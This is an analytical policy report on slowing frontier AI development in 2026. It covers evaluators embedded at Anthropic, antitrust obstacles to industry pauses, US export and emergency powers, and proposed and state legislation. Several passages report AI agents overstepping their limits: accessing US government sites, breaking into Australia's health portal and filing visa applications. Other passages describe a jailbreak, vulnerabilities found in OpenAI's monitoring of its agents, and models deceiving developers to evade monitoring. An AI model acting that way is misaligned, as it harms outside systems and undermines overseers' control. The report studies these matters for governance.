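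The same blog is sceptical of the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop the next one. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. This is a serious weakness because much of what makes a model easier to control also makes it more useful. An evaluator could examine the borderline cases, as Amodei suggests, but Anthropic has not announced a public log of how it uses new models during the wait.

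| Measure | Who decided, and could reverse it | Who outside could check it |
|---|---|---|
| End of the pause pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic | Anyone, since the policy is public |
| Training pause, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Nobody known; the company announced it afterwards |
| Training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody known |
| Wider pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Nobody known |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic | METR's staff, if asked; securities law penalises a false prospectus |
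| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic | METR's staff, if asked |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, though METR could also leave | METR, which may say publicly where Anthropic limits it |

METR estimated, from work it did at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80% of the acceleration coming from the use of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. So the company paused some training, published its chief executive's call to slow down, and completed a new model at about the same time. This breaks no promise, because Amodei never promised to halt, but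 it suggests that a pause of a few weeks makes little difference to a company whose progress is accelerating.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could give developers the trust they need in the second game. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. This works only if the evaluators can see the relevant information and report it to outsiders.

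Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes a fair way towards that. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October, describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the withheld information.

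Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

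The companies offered less at first. In September Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Three days later Anthropic had apparently softened. It told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

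The companies' worry about leaks is at least partly justified. An evaluator who works at one laboratory and then at another could carry secrets between them, and evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But outsiders may be unable to judge the danger without the facts a developer most wants to hide, such as how it made its models improve so quickly.

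METR's report on acceleration, which was separate from the embedded evaluation, raised the same problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful for its conclusions. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is reasonable for a company worried about a race. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and a rival deciding whether to wait would have to rely on it too.

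METR has some of the independence that this reliance requires. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, so one that displeased them might not be invited back. METR has still published findings that the companies would rather not have had. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

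Six people is also very few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He thought the comparison with banking worked against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

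A more important difference here is that bank examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can only sometimes persuade a company. After reviewing what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines that METR's updated review anticipated. But if METR's staff saw a dangerous training run begin, they could only object and, subject to redactions, tell the public. In terms of the first game, they raise the chance of detection, q, but the size of the fine depends on how much embarrassment hurts the company.

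### Why competitors may not simply agree

Pachocki's common limits and Amodei's second step both require developers to agree with one another, which may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a standard example is an agreement that each will produce less. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that some legal experts think a coordinated industry-wide pause could count as such an "output restriction".

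Antitrust law targets agreements between competitors. A company that slows down on its own is generally safe, and so is a rival that independently decides to do the same. Anthropic could therefore commit to using evaluators, and OpenAI could match that commitment. The legal risk begins when they agree on how much each will hold back.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court held that an association cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that they were agreeing on safety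 standards and would still compete on everything else. Courts are more tolerant of standards than of an agreement simply to slow down.

The two remedies under discussion are an antitrust exemption from Congress and guidance from the antitrust agencies. An exemption would protect the agreements it covered from government lawsuits and, depending on its wording, from private ones. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to create an exemption in July. The Department of Justice can issue a business review letter, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) an advisory opinion, to tell companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. Such guidance is quicker than legislation and easier to withdraw if it turns out badly, but it does not stop a customer or a competitor from suing.

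Amodei wants the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, through waivers or a standards body. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, does not expect to need a waiver. He cites airlines, which may share sensitive information for safety, and Obama-era guidance that let companies share information about cyberattacks. These are good precedents for telling a rival about a dangerous failure. But airlines do not use safety meetings to decide how many flights to run, so the precedents are much weaker for agreeing when each company will train its next model.

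Critics suspect the companies of seeking to form a cartel. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, accused the leading laboratories of using fear to bend the competition rules, and called the result "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation could keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

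They have reason to be wary, because a cartel has the same payoffs as the first game. Companies that fix prices all do better than they would by competing, but each is tempted to cheat. Antitrust law deliberately keeps them competing because customers usually gain from it. Whether developers should be allowed to agree to hold back depends on whether racing harms the public or only their profits, which the payoffs don't show. The terms of the deal would help answer that. If an outside body set the limit, and it applied only to dangerous training and left companies free to compete on price, the deal would be hard to describe as a cartel. If the largest companies wrote the rules and smaller ones had to pay the same compliance costs, Gomez would have a strong case.

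Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) resisted a formal exemption, and the most common answer was to oppose an exemption but welcome guidance. One warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought it would be a mistake even to ask officials to weigh lost competition against safety, because they lack the expertise and doing so might invite any number of other excuses. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts it quotes, so their answers are only a rough guide to professional opinion. Guidance still looks like the more promising route, but the FTC would have to issue some of it, and Ferguson does not sound keen.

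An unlawful agreement also could not replace regulation, because no court would enforce it. A developer that broke it would owe the others nothing, and they would all be back in the first game.

### What investors change

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Shareholders who expect rapid growth can make it harder for the company to slow down. If a delay lets a competitor take customers, the share price may fall, which would make it harder to raise money and pay staff in shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated mission against shareholders' returns. This gives Amodei some protection if he slows down but does not oblige him to do so.

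Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, Tech Trenches reports. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they had no notice. It also gives outsiders their only legally enforceable check on the delay, because a company can be held liable for lying in a prospectus. The blog shows very little trust in Anthropic but argues for this reason that the company really did postpone something. The liability, however, covers only false statements about the delay, not a decision to end it early.

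Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day Amodei publicised the delay, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't show that investors like restraint, because they had known since October that pretraining was late, and MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not consider a six-week delay a serious cost. January will be a better test if Amodei has to choose between extending the delay and starting on time.

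Some critics think that the warnings serve investors. Tech Trenches lists several that came close to a product launch or fundraising round, though the author concedes that he cannot prove anyone timed them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their concern. He is probably right, but a sincere chief executive in the first game would still race, because the payoffs don't depend on sincerity.

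### A race to the top?

Amodei calls his theory of how a company can change the industry from inside the "race to the top." Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the market then pushes other companies to copy it. For example, when job candidates tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

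He admits to "a real tension" in the method. It works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes.

Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and that its rivals copy both. He thinks this would be worthwhile only if the standards at the top were high enough, and he considers Anthropic's own "woefully inadequate". He adds that if the method also works from second place, as Amodei says in a footnote, Anthropic has less excuse for being in front. The recruitment story also worries him a little, because candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them. He accepts that Anthropic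 sometimes does the right thing even when that does the company real harm.

Mowshowitz's deeper complaint is about Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be done, or how he would find out that he was wrong. The promise means little unless someone knows what evidence would lead Amodei to stop.

In terms of the first game, Amodei hopes the race to the top will add a reward for waiting. If that reward were worth more than 1 whatever the rival did, each company would do better to wait, just as it would under an expected fine of more than 1. But a reputation for caution attracts recruits mainly while other companies are less cautious. Suppose the reward is 2 and goes only to a developer that waits alone. A then does better by waiting if B races (2 against 1) but by racing if B waits (4 against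 3), so it is not stable for both to wait.

Companies can, however, copy practices that require little sacrifice without giving up the race, and they have largely done so. After Anthropic published its scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar ones, and by February 2025 METR could list safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. OpenAI promised to match the embedded evaluators within days. Holding back the next model is a far greater sacrifice, and Google launched Gemini 4 Neon in the same month that Anthropic had meant to start pretraining.

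## What could the United States government stop?

Congress could forbid American companies to train frontier models. It went further with nuclear technology in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the sole owner of fissionable material. No private company could own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI. It is less clear how much the president and his agencies could stop without a new law, but in June 2026 they took two of Anthropic's most powerful models off the market in a day.

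### The export letter of 12 June

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter". Such a letter lets the Commerce Department require one company to get a licence for a named product without first writing a general rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, days after launching them.

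The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The restriction lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic in writing that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

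So the government can quickly stop a developer from selling a model. But the June letter met few of the other requirements for an enforcer. The department had not set a limit that Anthropic could have checked its models against beforehand. It also did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out. And Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but said in a statement quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

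The letter also did not restrict training, and Anthropic finished training another model in July. Export controls apply when a product crosses a border or reaches a foreign person, and neither happens when Americans train a model on computers in Virginia. The department could come closer to stopping training by writing a similar letter about a model still in training. The developer would then have to take its foreign staff off the project and could not move the weights to a data centre abroad. But a developer with enough American engineers and enough chips in the United States could lawfully finish the run.

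### Emergency powers, defence orders and consumer law

After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He could probably use it to stop a Chinese developer from renting American data centres. It would be harder to use against a training run that an American company pays for and carries out on its own chips, although government lawyers might be able to point to the company's foreign investors. The act also exempts the exchange of information, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

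The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer. It lets the president require companies to fill the government's orders before others, and allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In principle, the president could claim a data centre's whole capacity for defence work, leaving the developer with no computers to train on. But Congress wrote the act to increase production, and a court might well question an order that took computers the government had no use for.

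The government can also use the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used this power to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, and since then no general federal rule has required developers to tell the government that a run has begun. An agency with the power to stop a run might therefore not know that it was happening.

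The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has used its powers to have AI models destroyed. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum settled a case by agreeing to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. But that case was about how the company had treated its users' data. To stop a training run in progress, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that an unfinished model was likely to injure consumers, and it would have only a few months to do so.

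The government is also a large customer of AI developers. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* recounts that the government banned Anthropic across all federal agencies after a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models. The agency that handles federal purchasing then drafted contract terms allowing the government to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". In this case, officials were using their buying power to loosen a developer's limits. The ban did not cripple Anthropic, which went on to raise $81 billion from investors.

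None of these powers clearly allows an official to order a company to stop training. An administration that wanted to halt a training run at short notice would have to improvise, perhaps with an export letter aimed at the staff and a defence order for the computers. It might lose in court months later, but the orders might still stop the run. Anthropic obeyed the June letter at once, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for contracts and its employees' visas would probably do the same.

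### What the administration has set up

The administration has mostly chosen voluntary arrangements. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine their most advanced models for national security risks before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that some in the industry had expected a longer review. The White House stressed the order's limited scope, saying "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". By the time such a review begins, the developer has finished training the model and may have been using it internally for months.

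The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, leads the decision on which models qualify for review. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but called this discretion a "dangerous precedent". He thought the government could use it against companies it was clashing with, citing Anthropic as an example. The Commerce Department then acted against Anthropic under a different power. The department's stated concern about the jailbreak may have been genuine, but outsiders had no good way to tell because the letter was unpublished.

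The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, covers more stages of a model's development and use. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which are all five American frontier developers and their main supplier of chips. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of checks that each company promised. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and an internal team will make sure that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will also assess the monitoring. A board committee will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

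Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for breaking its promises. An auditor who discovered a dangerous training run would report it to the developer's own directors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditors, and the companies are to work out the standards among themselves. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it, but did not say what they would be. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken promise as deception if it misled customers, but that would not give the agency authority over the pace of training.

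After a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies in the Accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that each "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the January date. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, though each company still judges its own compliance.

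On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Görgen notes that the order gives the new term the old term's legal definition. A spam filter could therefore count as super intelligence in a federal document, at least until Congress adopts another definition. Any law against superintelligence will have to define the term carefully.

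The government does test frontier models, through a centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. By October it was called CAISSI, as in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), presumably to match the president's new vocabulary. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It was already testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

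These tests can be thorough. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can find out what a model can do. The centre also tests some unreleased models. But it cannot act on what it finds. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the result of the work as "voluntary product improvements".

CAISSI is also small and unsettled. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, and Anthropic raised about 8,000 times that in its share offering. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISSI as "tiny", still without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its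 research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, and this raised concerns about their independence. A regulator with power to block models would need many more people, and companies would need some assurance that its findings didn't depend on their standing with the president.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Its recommendations to the president are due within 120 days, in February 2027. Clayton says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force is considering whether to make developers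 report incidents.

One such incident involved Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems. But unlike a police officer, who has a criminal code to enforce, the Force has no statute on AI development to enforce. Mandatory reporting would at least let the government learn of failures sooner. But reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and Clayton has said that "we're also not holding people back from making these developments".

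The Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. Its task does not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model without defrauding anyone.

### One training run under two laws

Anything stronger would need an act of Congress, and the two most prominent proposals differ greatly. Amodei's has grown stricter over the year. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. It could block a model's deployment only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made those dangers worse. He proposed no power to block training, and he wanted protections against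 political favouritism. He thought tougher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

By November Amodei wanted the law to cover training and internal use as well. His five principles for it are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing. A public agency or licensed private testers would run the tests. Under the pacing principle, the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The speed limit is his waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend substantially, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

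Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence so broadly that the ban might cover systems close to today's. The bill would also pause all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. If a developer built a superintelligence anyway, the agency would supervise the system's destruction. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

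Suppose an American developer plans to start training a model on 1 March 2028 and finish on 30 June. It wants to use the model straight away to help build the next one, and to release it on 1 November. Suppose also that whichever law Congress passes takes effect on 1 January 2028, that Amodei's regulator is ready by then, and that the Sanders and Casar agency opens a year later. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010.)

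| Date | Present policy | Amodei's principles | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028, training due to start | The run starts, and the developer need not tell the government | The developer must first assess the risks, and the regulator may block the run | The developer may not start before the agency has opened and made its rules, in 2029 at the earliest |
| During training | The company monitors the run and an outside auditor reports to its board | Embedded evaluators can watch, and the regulator may step in if the model passes a threshold | The agency monitors the run, and the developer must never produce a superintelligence |
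| 30 June, training ends | The company can use the model for AI research at once | The model may not help improve its successors until 29 August to 28 September, or later if the agency extends the wait | The agency looks for dangerous capabilities and supervises their removal |
| 1 November, release | The government may examine the model from 2 October, if the developer agrees | Testing is mandatory, and the regulator may block release | The developer needs to satisfy the agency's rules |

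Under Amodei's principles, the model probably comes out on time unless the tests go badly. Under the bill, the training run starts at least ten months late and may never start. This is mainly because Amodei's regulator has to find a reason to block a run, while the bill keeps training illegal until the agency is ready. An understaffed agency would therefore let most runs through under Amodei's principles, but under the bill it would delay them, giving the AI companies a strong interest in seeing it well staffed.

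That feature makes the pause depend heavily on the president, who can normally fire a cabinet secretary at will. A president could prolong the pause by delaying the nomination of a secretary, or hasten its end by appointing someone who would open the agency quickly and write permissive rules. The permanent ban would still apply, but that secretary would largely decide which systems it covered.

Dissolution is about the heaviest penalty a company can face, so in the first game above it could deter even a developer with only a small chance of being caught. The threat is less credible against a company whose models run in hospitals, banks and government offices, because dissolving it would hurt its customers too. Prison for the people responsible may be the better deterrent, because it would not interrupt service.

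The delay from Amodei's waiting period would depend on how much the new model speeds up the developer's work. Suppose building the next model would take D days with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work s times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes D/s days. If the developer must wait W days, fewer than D, before using the new model, it works at the old pace for W days and at the new pace after that, so the work takes W + (D − W)/s days. The wait therefore delays the next model by W(1 − 1/s) days.

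If D is 180 days and W is 60, a new model that doubles the pace would finish the work in 90 days without the wait and 120 with it. A model that makes the work ten times as fast would finish in 18 days without the wait and 72 with it. The rule therefore has most effect when AI is doing most of the work, which is when Amodei wants it to. Still, if each model could design its successor almost instantly, a developer could get through about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day one. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who called the proposed waits "too fast" and thought nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. On these figures he is right, unless the agency makes full use of its power to extend the wait.

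Other critics doubt that a regulator could use the power to block at all. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose later. If so, a regulator that judges models case by case will approve some that it shouldn't, and the companies will continue "with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but asks, on thezvi, how they would be enforced. He thinks a company could easily game a compulsory risk report. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another, its scaling policy, as the real one.

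The bill avoids part of this problem because nobody has to judge individual models during the pause. But the pause ends when the agency has rules for "safe and secure development", and the agency would then face the same scientific difficulty with the next model a developer brought to it.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei now promises to make his principles one of his top priorities as chief executive, and wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Bullock proposes a good test, in which somebody writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic then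 says publicly whether it supports it.

### The administration's objections

Trump's main argument against binding limits is that the United States could lose its lead over China. When he refused to sign the first version of his June order, he said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". 80,000 Hours estimates the lead at six and a half months, so a single 90-day wait would use up less than half of it. But the wait would apply to every generation of models, and three in a row could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. The argument is even stronger against an open-ended pause. Both designs are meant to address it by holding China back too, Amodei's through tighter export controls and the bill's through export controls and international agreements.

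The White House has also argued that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The speech objection has some legal basis, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It would matter most if the government tried to stop a developer from publishing a model. It seems much weaker against a rule about training, because a company that is training a model is not yet communicating anything to anyone. The innovation objection is harder to dismiss, because a pause would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Amodei himself cites the benefits of AI as a reason not to stop.

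Görgen reports that Trump saw "tremendous self-policing" among the companies and said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. The companies' record that summer gives little support to the claim of self-policing. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. The FBI investigates crimes, and training a dangerous model is not a federal crime.

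### Where the legislation stands

It is unclear whether Sanders and Casar have formally introduced their bill. On 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called it "forthcoming", while MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it that day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public and that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. Casar was still promoting it on 30 November, but no committee appears to have taken it up. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has had a bill number, S. 4214, since March. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other House members introduced the much milder Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that this act would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines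 for using AI agents.

Amodei's principles are further from becoming law, since they are an outline in an essay that no member of Congress has yet turned into a bill. All pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats won majorities in the November midterms, which should make it easier to get a hearing for either design. But Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

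## Can American states, courts, the European Union or Britain act instead?

Trump cannot veto a state law, and four of the five American frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) have their headquarters in California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group instead (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

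### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and is mainly a disclosure law. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. The law firm ZwillGen describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system.

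The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is valuable because most rules apply only when a model is released. But the office has no power to act on the summaries, so it cannot order a developer to stop using or training a model.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to comply with its own framework. This makes a company's promises enforceable, which the White House Accord does not. If a developer's framework included a pledge to pause, California could fine it for carrying on. However, the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. A $1 million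 fine is also far too small to deter a developer that expects to gain billions by racing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. The act is stricter than California's law about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power under the act as broad. New York could therefore tighten the details without a new law, but the office probably could not use a disclosure law to require a licence for training.

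The act was stronger when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It then prohibited deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. It would still have allowed a developer to train such a model. Hochul had already agreed with legislators to amend the act, complaining of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 brought the text close to California's and probably removed the prohibition.

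New York's definition of an incident may also miss the kind of failure that alarmed people in 2026. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute whether those conditions were met well past the 72-hour reporting deadline.

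Neither act lets an official stop a training run. A state that wanted this power would need a new law, and developers could respond by training elsewhere. States can regulate some conduct beyond their borders by setting conditions on what is sold within them. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, wherever the pigs had lived. Similarly, California could perhaps ban the sale of models trained without certain safeguards. But such a ban would not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas.

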